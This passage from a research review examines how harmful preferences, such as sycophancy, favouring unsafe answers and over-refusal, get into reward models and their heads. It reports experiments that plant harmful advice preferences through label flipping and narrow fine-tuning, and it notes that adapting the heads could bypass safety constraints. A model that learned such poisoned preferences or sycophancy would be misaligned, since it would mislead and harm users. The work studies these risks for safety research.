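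An auditor can also decide beforehand which features to look for, as *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) does for HH-RLHF. *SEAL* distinguishes target features, which the dataset is supposed to teach, from spoiler features, which a reward model may pick up by accident. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and a positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo labelled both responses in all 160,800 pairs. The team then regressed a reward model's scores on the labels to estimate how many points each feature adds when the others stay the same, which they call the feature imprint.

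Revel and colleagues compared two single-head reward models from OpenAssistant. Harmlessness added 2.09 points to the reward in the model trained partly on HH-RLHF, but subtracted 0.85 in an earlier model trained only on question answering, summaries and instructions. The earlier model thus tended to score harmful responses higher, although its training data were not about safety. Revel and colleagues do not explain why, but the model may have learned to reward direct compliance. Training on HH-RLHF also reduced the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

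*SEAL* (2024), a preprint, tested the spoilers by having another language model reword 1 per cent of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and changes in how positive a response sounded were the only significant predictor of new errors. This finding about tone needs caution because, in the preprint's appendix, two smaller language models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness but hardly at all about tone or eloquence.

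A third approach has a language model propose the explanations. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model uses them to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the principles from the judgements. A language model reads individual pairs of responses and suggests rules that would explain each choice. The algorithm groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each remaining rule to the pairs. It then keeps the rules that best reproduce the original choices. In a small test with 30 artificial pairs that rewarded false, useless or rude answers, the recovered principles often closely matched the ones used to make the data.

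On real data, Findeis and colleagues found mostly stylistic biases. A rule to select responses with numbered lists predicted 73 per cent of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied, and a rule to select overly long responses predicted 57 per cent on LMArena. When Movva and colleagues ran the same algorithm on LMArena, none of its top ten principles mentioned the preference for unsafe responses. One possible reason is that the default settings discard any principle that applies to less than 10 per cent of the pairs, and explicit refusals occur in only 8.8 per cent. A rare preference can still be strong, and its rarity doesn't indicate how much damage it could do.

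### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the harmful preference that this research has studied longest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that a 2023 analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues found that responses were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. The simple explanation that followed was that people like agreement and so teach models to flatter them.

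Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation with a finer measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Agreement is a fault only if the user's claim doesn't deserve it, so they had a language model judge both the claim and how far each response supported it. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

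| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, then, much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. LMArena is more worrying because its users favour agreement most strongly where it is least appropriate, such as when someone defends having treated a friend badly. Its overall gap rises from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. When two other language models graded the responses, every dataset's overall gap kept the same sign, but any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54 to 61 per cent of pairs.

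It is also unclear how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from such votes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

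That result concerns policies, and a reward head could still learn sycophancy from LMArena's votes. The study also suggests that a head could get sycophancy from its backbone. Yang and colleagues found a direction inside each final model that they could adjust to make the model more or less sycophantic. Backbones usually start out as language models of this kind, so their embeddings may already contain a sycophancy axis that principal component analysis could turn into a head.

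### From a preference in the data to a head

All these studies find correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't tell whether a feature caused anyone's choice. A reward model can learn from these correlations even if they aren't causal, but the cause matters when fixing the data. Reversing the labels on the sustainability pairs would reward irrelevant lectures, so that dataset needs prompts for which the environment is relevant.

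The short descriptions can also mislead. LMArena's refusal feature is active in 16 per cent of pairs, but only 8.8 per cent contain an explicit refusal, so at least two-fifths of the pairs that activate it must contain no explicit refusal. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their method would therefore probably miss harmful preferences such as one for confident but false medical advice, however common they were.

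A preference in the data also need not become a reward head. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) points out that autoencoder features are learned separately from the reward, so they may not match anything the reward model uses. A reward model may also fail to learn the annotators' choices. OpenAssistant's later model scored the rejected response higher in 26 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs, and Revel and colleagues found this more likely when the chosen response was sexually explicit or manipulative. In those cases, the model's ranking may have been better than the annotators'.

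A preference that survives training could also be spread across many heads, each scoring compliant responses only slightly higher, so that none stands out when an auditor examines them one at a time.

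## Audits of trained heads: what they turn out to measure

A preference in the data can end up in one head, in many or in none, and only tests on trained heads can show which. In a basic test of this kind, Luo and colleagues took the 100 principal components with the largest eigenvalues on each backbone and counted how often each one scored the correct response higher on benchmark pairs.

### The best heads and the missing worst ones

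The table shows some results for Gemma-2B as percentages of pairs. Components are numbered from 0, starting with the one along which responses differ most.

| Attribute | Single trained head | Best component | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 69.0 | 96.4 | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 34 |
| Reasoning | 75.9 | 82.1 | 32 |
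| Safety | 75.9 | 74.5 | 0 and 8 |

The score for humour is impressive, even though the test had only a little over 80 humour pairs and picking the best of 100 heads afterwards inflates the score. If all 100 heads had guessed at random, the best would have reached only about 64 per cent.

It is less clear that head 9 measures humour. It also ties for first place on user-friendliness, so it may reward a casual tone that suits both. RPR, the source of the humour pairs, attaches two attributes to each pair, and the response that is better on one is worse on the other. When head 9 scores the funnier response higher, it therefore also favours the response that is worse on the other attribute, and Luo and colleagues do not report what that attribute is.

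The safety results don't point to a component that specializes in safety. No component beat the trained head, and one of the two best, head 0, also has the highest score on RewardBench as a whole, so it probably tracks general quality. On the Llama 3 8B reward model, head 0 was again the best on both safety and RewardBench as a whole, and there it did beat the trained head on safety, by 88.6 per cent to 86.8. Luo and colleagues also fitted head weights to safety pairs and found them spread fairly evenly across the 100 heads, whereas the weights for ordinary chat were concentrated on the first few.

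An audit for harm needs the worst heads as well as the best, but the table omits the worst. Charts in the appendix plot all 4,096 heads, counting each component and its reverse, but Luo and colleagues say only that most scores fall within a certain range and a few are outliers. The most useful missing number would be the safety score of a head that users are likely to favour. For example, someone who wants jokes would give head 9 a high weight, but its safety score could be anything below 74.5 per cent.

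Successful adaptation doesn't show that individual heads measure anything meaningful. Random heads achieved most of the principal components' gain on RPR and scored slightly higher than them on safety. After fitting to 15 safety pairs, heads with uniformly random entries scored 80.0 per cent on Gemma-2B and 90.3 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 78.3 and 88.5 for the principal components. Both gaps are smaller than the spread between repeated draws of the 15 pairs. A weighted sum can therefore rank responses well on safety when none of its heads measures safety, and presumably it can also rank them badly when none of its heads looks harmful.

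### Whether each head has a role of its own

Models like MiCRo seem more likely to have heads with separate meanings, because training fits the heads to people's choices and a router decides where each one applies. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* puts such models through three tests:

- **Coherence:** whether the prompts that the router sends to a head have something in common.
- **Correspondence:** whether the head does better than the others on those prompts, and whether changing its weight changes the model's choices as expected.
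- **Composability:** whether new weights can combine the heads into a preference that the model did not learn in training.

For the first test, the researchers sorted Reddit questions into four subjects: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained models with five heads without using the subject labels. They named each head after the most common subject among the 50 validation questions where it had the most weight. A head's purity is the share of its top 50 test questions that belong to that subject.

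| Measure | Ordinary mixture | MiCRo | Mixture with added penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity (%) | 60.8 | 50.3 | 84.8 |
| Share of the four subjects covered | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between heads' margins | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Head's advantage on its own subject (points) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Accuracy on all pairs (%) | 72.9 | 72.6 | 70.2 |

The purity of the first two models is less impressive than it seems, because academic questions make up 41 per cent of the test set and a router that ignored the subject would score about 41. In both models the router gave all five heads almost equal weight on every prompt, and no head was noticeably better than the others at anything. These results suggest that MiCRo's heads mostly do the same thing before any adaptation, although its developers warned that one of them might encode malicious intent.

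The third model has the same architecture and adds three penalties, or regularizers, to the training loss. If π(x) is the router's list of weights for prompt x, H is entropy (a measure of how evenly the weights are spread), K is the number of heads and Δᵢ is the margin of head i, the addition is

λ₁ · E[H(π(x))] / log K − λ₂ · H(E[π(x)]) / log K + λ₃ · average of corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)² over pairs of heads.

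The first term makes the router use few heads for each prompt, the second makes it use all heads about equally over the dataset, and the third makes the heads disagree. Suppose there are two heads, half the prompts are about cooking and half about law, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both ½. Weighting the heads equally on every prompt makes the first two terms add up to ½ − ½ = 0. Always using the first head gives 0 − 0 = 0. Using one head for cooking and the other for law gives 0 − ½ = −½, so training favours that division.

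All three penalties matter. In a single run without the third, the router divided up the prompts, but the heads' margins correlated at 0.78 and no head had a real advantage on its subject. Another setting reached a purity of 92 per cent even though the router sent nearly everything to one head. Purity is based on ranking prompts within each head, so a head that the model hardly uses can still look coherent. An auditor should therefore check how much weight each head gets before interpreting its highest-ranked prompts.

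To test whether a head causes the choices associated with it, the researchers trained models with ten heads on RPR, stating the desired attribute in each training prompt. At test time they removed that statement and set the router weights by hand. For each of 17 attributes, they picked the head whose top 100 prompts most often asked for it and raised its weight in steps from 0.25 to 1. At full weight, the head corrected more than 60 per cent of the pairs the model had got wrong without it. A head that ranked pairs at random would correct half of them, so the small number of correct pairs that became wrong is more convincing evidence. Randomly chosen heads also changed many preferences, though less effectively.

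The third test froze the heads of models trained on general preference data and adapted only the router, using 50 pairs for each of seven RPR attributes. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 per cent with the penalties, and by 9.6 points to 53.5 per cent without them. Five pairs were enough for a gain of about 14 points. The effect on a policy was smaller. On creativity, a judge model preferred the responses of a policy trained on the reward adapted to that attribute in 53.0 per cent of comparisons, and those of a policy trained on the unadapted reward in 45.5 per cent.

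Because the heads combine so easily, they could also be combined in harmful ways. The researchers warn in their ethics statement that adaptation could bypass safety constraints, but they did not check whether fitting the router to a benign attribute changes how the model ranks harmful responses.

### Heads that receive harmful requests

The model had 20 heads, and its general preference data came from preference-700K, a large public collection. For each head, a language model described the 20 prompts on which that head had the most weight. Most of the 20 descriptions name a task, such as competition mathematics or writing code, but three are about harmful, illegal or unethical requests. The router had separated these requests from the rest without anyone labelling them.

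This does not make the three heads harmful. On the 10% of test prompts where each had the most weight, they agreed with the dataset's choices 3.4, 6.8 and 8.0 percentage points more often than the average head did. This is mild evidence against the worst case, in which the router sends dangerous questions to a head that rewards dangerous answers. The evidence is only mild because the researchers report neither the heads' absolute accuracy on those prompts nor how often the dataset's choices favoured the harmful response. The 3.4-point advantage is also the smallest of all 20 heads, while the head for competition mathematics has a 32-point advantage.

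The other 17 heads may be the bigger problem. A head learns from a pair in proportion to its router weight, so heads that rarely receive harmful requests get little training on how to rank the answers. When a user's adaptation pairs change the router, it could start sending some of those requests to these heads. The three specialists' advantages are small, which suggests that the typical head ranks answers to harmful requests almost as well, but an average over 20 heads can hide one that does much worse.

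It is also hard to predict which head an adaptation will favour. Fitting the router to innovativeness gave the largest increase in weight to a head that normally handles questions with factual errors or absurd premises. The descriptions of heads can also be wrong. One head, used on software engineering questions, tended to get less weight on prompts that matched its description than on prompts that did not.

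### From the prompts a head receives to the responses it rewards

A description of prompts cannot show how a head judges the responses. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, therefore ranked preference pairs by the head's contribution, its router weight multiplied by its margin. A head with a weight of 0.8 and a margin of 2 contributes 1.6, whereas one with a weight of 0.01 and a margin of 5 contributes only 0.05, because the model hardly uses it on that prompt. For each head, GPT-5 read the ten pairs with the largest contributions, labelled with the response the head favoured, and described the pattern.

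Wang and colleagues applied this to 20 unlabelled heads trained on preference-700K and another 20 trained on Reddit. More than half of the first group favour detailed, structured or step-by-step answers, and three have identical descriptions about following format instructions. Some reward things no developer would ask for. One favours generic textbook exposition over a direct answer, and another favours broad, tangential exposition over following the instructions. Unlabelled heads can therefore capture unwanted preferences, although the ones found here would waste a reader's time rather than injure anyone.

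One head more relevant to harm is described as preferring "Detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections". That preference is good if the prompts were harmless but harmful if they asked for help with a crime, and it is unclear from the description which they were. On Reddit, one head rewards blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies, and another rewards decisive advice over hedged advice. Both could do damage on questions about suicide or medication, though nobody has tested them on such questions.

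None of the 40 descriptions mentions harmful requests, even though GPT-5's instructions included "responds directly to sensitive requests rather than refusing" as an example of a possible answer. But ten pairs are a small sample of what a head does, and they are the pairs on which it has the most influence, so a harmful preference on rare prompts would be easy to miss. On preference-700K, a head's contributions had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with another model's judgement of how well each pair fitted the description.

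Individual heads also had little influence on the outcome. Removing a head changed the model's choice in 1.3 per cent of that head's top pairs on preference-700K and in 7.2 per cent on Reddit. At the default weights, a single bad head would seldom decide which response wins, but that protection could disappear once adaptation raises the head's weight.

This work comes closest to screening unlabelled heads for harmful content, but Wang and colleagues did not run their heads on a set of harmful requests. No published study appears to have scored every unlabelled head of a reward model on pairs of harmful and sound responses.

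### Whether heads capture individual tastes

LoRe and PReF rest on the idea that people differ in ways that a few head weights can express. If that is true, a harmful taste shared by a few users could get its own head. Eldagla and colleagues tested the idea by removing each user's personal deviation from the fitted reward, leaving only the direction that everyone shares. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs per user, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result held when they dropped the penalty on personal terms or looked only at users with at least 200 pairs. On PRISM too, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did.

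To check whether the method could detect personal tastes, the team also ran two controls with planted preferences. In the first, 60 artificial users disagreed on more than a third of the distinct response pairs, and a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points. In the second, the team added opposite preferences for two groups of users to the embeddings from PRISM, which raised accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. The added signal was half the size of a typical difference between two responses, so the method could still have missed weaker tastes. It also matched only about half of the artificial users to the right direction.

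These results make it less likely that a head fitted to either dataset has captured the harmful preferences of a few users, but the main figure is an average and would not reveal a very small group. If two of the 200 users had such preferences, and personal terms improved the predictions for each of them by 20 points, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, which is about the size of the noise. Community Alignment also has almost no pairs on which a user could express a preference for harm.

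LoRe's columns were even less informative. On the same data, they predicted 99.5 per cent of the training choices but only 61 per cent of new ones, which is worse than the original reward model's 64 per cent without any fitting. Such columns mostly reflect the training pairs, so an auditor who interpreted them would learn little about what people want.

The formatting fault in LoRe's released code made every column detect the brackets around rejected responses. This is a documented case of unintended capture, though of something harmless. Ordinary evaluation could not expose the fault, but it might have been noticed because separate columns all pointed the same way and accuracy was 98 per cent on questions about which people disagree. The code was also supposed to keep the columns close to the pretrained reward head, but it mistakenly loaded the model without that head and used a column from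 an internal layer instead. Anyone who compared the columns with this reference would have been comparing them with an arbitrary direction.

Eldagla and colleagues also compared the shared direction with directions for 11 named concepts, which they obtained from contrasting texts written by a language model. The pretrained reward head had a cosine similarity of 0.42 with safety and −0.40 with sycophancy. For the shared direction fitted to Community Alignment, the figures were 0.03 and −0.03, which a random direction could easily reach. Yet in a similar fit, the new direction predicted 70.5 per cent of people's choices, against 63.6 for the pretrained head. Concept directions depend on which model writes the texts, and the team did not test the new direction on harmful requests. Still, the comparison suggests that refitting a head on data with few safety questions could improve its measured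 accuracy while weakening its connection to safety. Such a head might no longer penalize harmful preferences, even if it had not captured any.

### Objectives that have names

When an objective is named, researchers can at least compare its score with the name. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers freeze a reward model, train a new linear classifier on its embeddings, and measure how accurately the classifier labels unseen responses. The benchmark therefore tests whether the backbone supplies the information a head would need, rather than testing the model's existing heads.

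No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. On harmlessness, where the classifier only had to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 90.9 per cent. UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B both scored 54.5 per cent, lower than any of the baseline models Huo and colleagues included.

Two identical scores suggest that the classifiers gave every response the more common label, "harmful". RM-Gemma-2B's score of 45.5 on a three-way version, which adds a category for minor harm, supports this. It is exactly the score a classifier would get by labelling every response "harmless" if the other 54.5 per cent were harmful to some degree. The classifiers may have failed because they had too little training, with only one pass over roughly 12,000 examples each. RM-Mistral-7B scored 67.3 on the two-way test and 79.3 on the three-way test, which should be harder, so the scores are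 evidently not very stable.

With that caution, MRMBench bears on unlabelled heads. If a backbone's embeddings contained no linear information about harm, none of its heads could consistently reward or penalize harm. Where a simple classifier reaches 90.9 per cent, the embeddings contain information that any head could use to do either. Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the benchmark score correlated above 0.8 with how often the policy's answers beat those of the untrained policy. However, the ten reward models differed in size and training data, so the better ones were probably better at everything, and the correlation does not show that information about harm made a policy safer.

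An objective's name can also describe it accurately on dangerous prompts but poorly on others. The harmlessness reward that favoured refusing to discuss yogurt is one example, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* gives another, from a policy that takes its objective weights in the prompt. A user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and advises checking local laws and getting a licence, which is arguably the best of the three answers. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. This single example shows the policy's behaviour, not the reward for each answer, but it is consistent with a reward that has learned to favour refusal in general.

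In the composability test of *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, ArmoRM, which has 19 labelled heads, ranked the funnier response higher in only 14 per cent of the humour pairs, and adapting it with 50 pairs did not change that figure. Its router weights cannot be negative, so if every head scores the serious response higher, no choice of weights can make the funny one win. This makes ArmoRM bad at personalization, but probably also hard to turn towards harmful responses with a few adaptation pairs. For the mixture of unlabelled heads with added penalties, adaptation raised the figure from 30 to 81 per cent, reversing its original preference. Nobody has measured whether 50 pairs could also reverse its ranking of harmful and sound responses.

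## Experiments that plant or remove a harmful preference

Audits show what a head rewards but seldom why. Three teams have tested causes directly by changing a reward model's training data and checking whether its preferences changed. All three used models with a single reward head, so any conclusion about unlabelled heads is an inference from their results.

### Bad advice in one domain

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Dhruv Puri and Nikhil Prakash looked for emergent misalignment in reward models. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow, harmful dataset makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first showed it in 2025, when they trained language models on insecure code and the models began to misbehave in other conversations.

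Puri and Prakash used two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. They briefly trained each one further on 1,000 pairs, all medical or all financial, and labelled the harmful advice as chosen. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound response advises having a doctor see her that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. The two responses in a pair were similar in length and hedging. The user never stated a belief or a plan, so the model could not simply learn to reward agreement.

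The test used 799 new pairs from eight domains. A different language model wrote them, so the reward models could not rely on the style of the earlier pairs. Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the chosen one was more polite. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the Llama-based model scored the harmful response higher.

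| Test domain | Before | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0 | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Financial | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home repair | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Medical | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| Sports | 0 | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Technology and security | 0 | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| All | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

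The averages over the seven domains outside the training data are 86.0 per cent after medical training and 97.3 per cent after financial training. The Qwen-based model reached 91.5 and 95.7 per cent, respectively, over all eight domains.

The politeness control is needed because any narrow training can disturb a reward model. Politeness training had about a tenth of the effect of harmful labels, and part of that effect may come from wording, since the politer training responses and the harmful test responses both contained extra hedging. These runs changed the backbone only through a small set of added parameters. When Puri and Prakash retrained the whole Llama-based model, the control model preferred the harmful response in 19 per cent of all pairs and 40 per cent of the medical ones. Training on a thousand harmless pairs can therefore do considerable damage, although it did not reverse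 the overall preference.

The harmful preference was weaker outside requests for advice. On 800 pairs built around eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9 per cent of cases after medical training and 36.9 per cent after financial training. The Qwen-based model did so in 23.7 and 51.0 per cent. The results varied widely by question. After financial training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 90 per cent of pairs about trouble with a husband and 68 per cent of those about making a quick buck, but in only 3 per cent of those about historical figures. The questions about husbands and quick money closely resemble the advice questions in the training data, so the model seems to have learned to reward bad advice more than harm in general.

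### What a benchmark would show

The change had little effect on scores on RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both versions still beat the unaltered Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9, so a developer comparing either version with the Qwen-based model by overall score would pick the one that prefers harmful advice.

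The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3, but even that might not cause concern. After medical training, the score for following precise instructions fell by 11.9 points, slightly more than the 11.0-point drop in safety. The published benchmark tables omit the politeness control, so it is unclear how much of either drop any narrow training would cause.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. One method, direct preference optimization, which uses both responses in each pair, raised the Llama model's preference for harmful answers from 24.8 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent. Yet none of the 800 answers the resulting models wrote to open-ended questions was misaligned. The comparison with reward models is loose, because a language model has no reward score and the researchers had to compare the probabilities it assigned to the answers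 instead. The results do show that a language model can rank harmful text higher without writing any.

Nobody trained a policy on the altered reward models, so the harm they would pass on to users is unknown. Puri and Prakash consider some harm plausible because Jørgenvåg and colleagues found in 2026 that training on rewards can misalign open models after a short warm-up.

### The head stayed put and the embeddings moved

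A linear head's score is the product of the head's length, the embedding's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Training could change the head, but it turned the head by less than half a degree and barely changed its length. The embeddings also kept their length, about 145 in the Llama-based model, but their directions changed. The average scores in the table follow from the published lengths and cosines.

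| Llama-based model | Angle between sound and harmful embeddings | Average score, sound | Average score, harmful | Harmful minus sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.6° | 30.1 | −7.0 | −37.1 |
| Politeness control | 4.0° | 0.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Medical training | 3.5° | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Financial training | 4.0° | −0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The embeddings of sound and harmful responses moved closer together both with harmful labels and in the control. With harmful labels they also rotated, leaving the harmful responses between 1.0 and 1.5 degrees closer to the head than the sound ones. This small difference is enough for the harmful responses to win, because only the sign of the margin decides the winner.

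The embeddings drew together before the preference reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, 70 per cent of the original difference in angle to the head had disappeared, yet the model still preferred the sound response in more than 90 per cent of pairs. This order is unsurprising in the harmful runs, since a margin that goes from −37 to +3 has to pass through small values. The control is more informative because it lost over nine-tenths of its margin even though none of its labels favoured harm. In the language models that Puri and Prakash trained on full pairs, the preference for harm rose while the embeddings moved further apart, so their results do not show that embeddings must draw together before a preference can reverse.

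### What this could mean for a shared backbone

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes LoRe's basis functions as reward heads that share a common backbone. ArmoRM, MiCRo and Decomposed Reward Models are built the same way. Retraining the backbone could therefore change what every head rewards without changing any head's parameters. This is an inference, as no published study appears to have tried this on a multi-head model.

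A head of length one can't produce a margin larger than the distance between two embeddings, which gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In the Llama-based model, a sound and a harmful response were typically about 70 units apart before the extra training and 9 afterwards, so any head of that length would have lost most of its capacity to separate them, whatever it measured. Whether it then favoured the harmful response would depend on its direction relative to the remaining difference between the embeddings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identify a related problem in their two-head model, where the shared representation can encode the type of prompt as if it affected the reward, and both heads then rely on that flawed representation.

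The effect of altering a backbone also depends on whether the heads are fitted before or after the change. Wang and colleagues froze ArmoRM's backbone before fitting its heads, so heads fitted to good labels on an already altered backbone might compensate for some of the damage, while heads fitted earlier could not. If a developer later swapped in an updated backbone and kept the old heads, ArmoRM's safety head might no longer reward safety, even though its name and weights were unchanged. Comparing the old and new head files would show no difference.

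### Removing a preference that nobody planted

Movva and colleagues instead started from a harmful preference already present in the data. They trained a reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, on votes from LMArena. It chose the right response in only 8.9 per cent of RewardBench 2's safety items, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which means it consistently preferred wrong responses. They then flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which their autoencoder's refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent, while accuracy on the other abilities, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

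Since only the labels changed, the improvement is good evidence that LMArena's votes caused much of the problem. Random flips might also have helped a little, because noisy labels tend to move a worse-than-chance model back towards chance, but they probably would not have taken it well past 25 per cent. The repair was also small relative to the two LMArena releases, which contained about 240,000 votes before filtering.

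The repaired model still got more than half of the safety items wrong, whereas the Llama-based Skywork model scored 96.3 per cent before its extra training. Flipping more labels might help, but it could also train the model to reward refusal itself, as apparently happened with the harmlessness reward that favoured refusing to discuss yogurt.

### How much depends on which labels are wrong

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of bad data used to train reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The training data was about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. In some runs they reversed the labels on a small share of the pairs, and in others they removed pairs that seemed mislabelled or unhelpful. They used a sparse autoencoder to choose which pairs to reverse or remove, and compared the results with random selection. The scores are percentages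 on the original RewardBench, where the model compares two responses at a time.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% of labels reversed, selected | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% reversed, selected | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 5% reversed, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 4% of pairs removed, selected | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
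| 4% removed, random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

Reversing 5 per cent of the labels at random hardly affected safety, but reversing about 500 selected labels, a tenth as many, lowered the safety score by 8 or 9 points. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a reward model will learn about harm. A small group of annotators who agree on a harmful preference could do more damage than a larger group of careless ones, because their errors would all reinforce the same preference. The chat scores did not help identify the selected changes, just as the overall benchmark score was little help with the Skywork models.

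The benefit of cleaning is less certain. Removing 4 per cent of the pairs gave the best result for both models, but the gains over random removal were only 1.2 and 2.1 points. The smaller model's safety score varied between 91.2 and 93.0 under random removal alone, depending on how many pairs were removed.

In the worst run that Shi and colleagues report, which used a variant of their selection method, the model still ranked 63 per cent of the safety pairs correctly. In contrast, an extra round of training on 1,000 pairs reversed the Skywork models' rankings almost completely. One likely reason for the difference is that all the labels in that extra round were harmful, whereas Shi and colleagues mixed the reversed labels with at least 19 times as many unaltered ones. Ordinary preference data are closer to the mixed case, with a harmful minority among many sound choices.

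### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have planted a harmful minority preference in a dataset, split the result into several heads, and looked for the preference in each one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) did roughly the reverse, mostly in simulated control tasks. Its artificial users all wanted to avoid unsafe behaviour but had different goals, such as moving fast or standing still. One group supplied ten times as much data as the others. A single reward model learned the shared safety rule but also over-rewarded the majority's goal.

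Lin and Brown also proved that, once one group's share of the data passes a threshold, a single reward model fitted to unlimited data ranks every outcome as that group does. The threshold depends on how the groups' rankings differ, but by their formula it is never below one half. If the majority's preferences are sound, a harmful minority could therefore have no effect on a single head's rankings. Methods with several heads are designed to recover minority preferences, so they might recover the harmful one too.

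The experiment could begin with a dataset that has reliable safety labels and annotator identifiers. In separate runs, the researchers would change the choices of 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the annotators on medical questions to favour harmful advice. Each method would then learn its heads from the same data, and the researchers would score every head, and its reverse where the method permits one, on harmful and sound answers in all eight advice domains. Scoring the heads matters more than describing them in words, since most principal components are hard to describe briefly.

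These experiments need two comparisons. A run with no planted preference would show which heads favour harm anyway. A run with a harmless planted preference, such as politeness, would show whether the method can detect a minority of that size. Without the second run, failing to find the harmful preference would be weak evidence that no head had learned it.

The methods should give different results:

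- **Decomposed Reward Models:** With a fixed backbone, Luo and colleagues' heads hardly depend on the labels, so the planted and unplanted runs should produce nearly the same heads. A head that favoured harm in both would be a product of the response pairs, not of the minority. The planted labels could have a larger effect if they were also used to train the backbone.
- **LoRe and PReF:** These methods use annotators' identities, so they have the best chance of giving the minority its own head. Eldagla and colleagues' controls suggest that this can work, though not reliably, when the planted tastes are strong.
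- **MiCRo:** Shen and colleagues' method doesn't use annotators' identities. If 10 per cent of annotators choose harm on the same prompts as everyone else, a single head can reproduce the overall split by giving sound answers a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of winning. A separate harmful head is more likely if the minority mostly answers different prompts, because the router can then tell those prompts apart.

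The last stage would fit the head weights to new users whose adaptation pairs contain nothing harmful, because adaptation can itself introduce preferences. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) built a reward model that takes its preferences from example pairs in its input. They flipped a share of the examples about moral dilemmas and measured how closely the model's choices followed that share. A model that follows flipped examples closely would presumably follow harmful ones too, even if its training data were sound. With harmless adaptation pairs, researchers could compare the planted and unplanted runs and attribute any extra preference for harmful advice to the minority's choices. They could then train a policy on the adapted reward to test whether the preference appears in its answers to users.

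## A deployed case: the user-feedback reward in GPT-4o, April 2025

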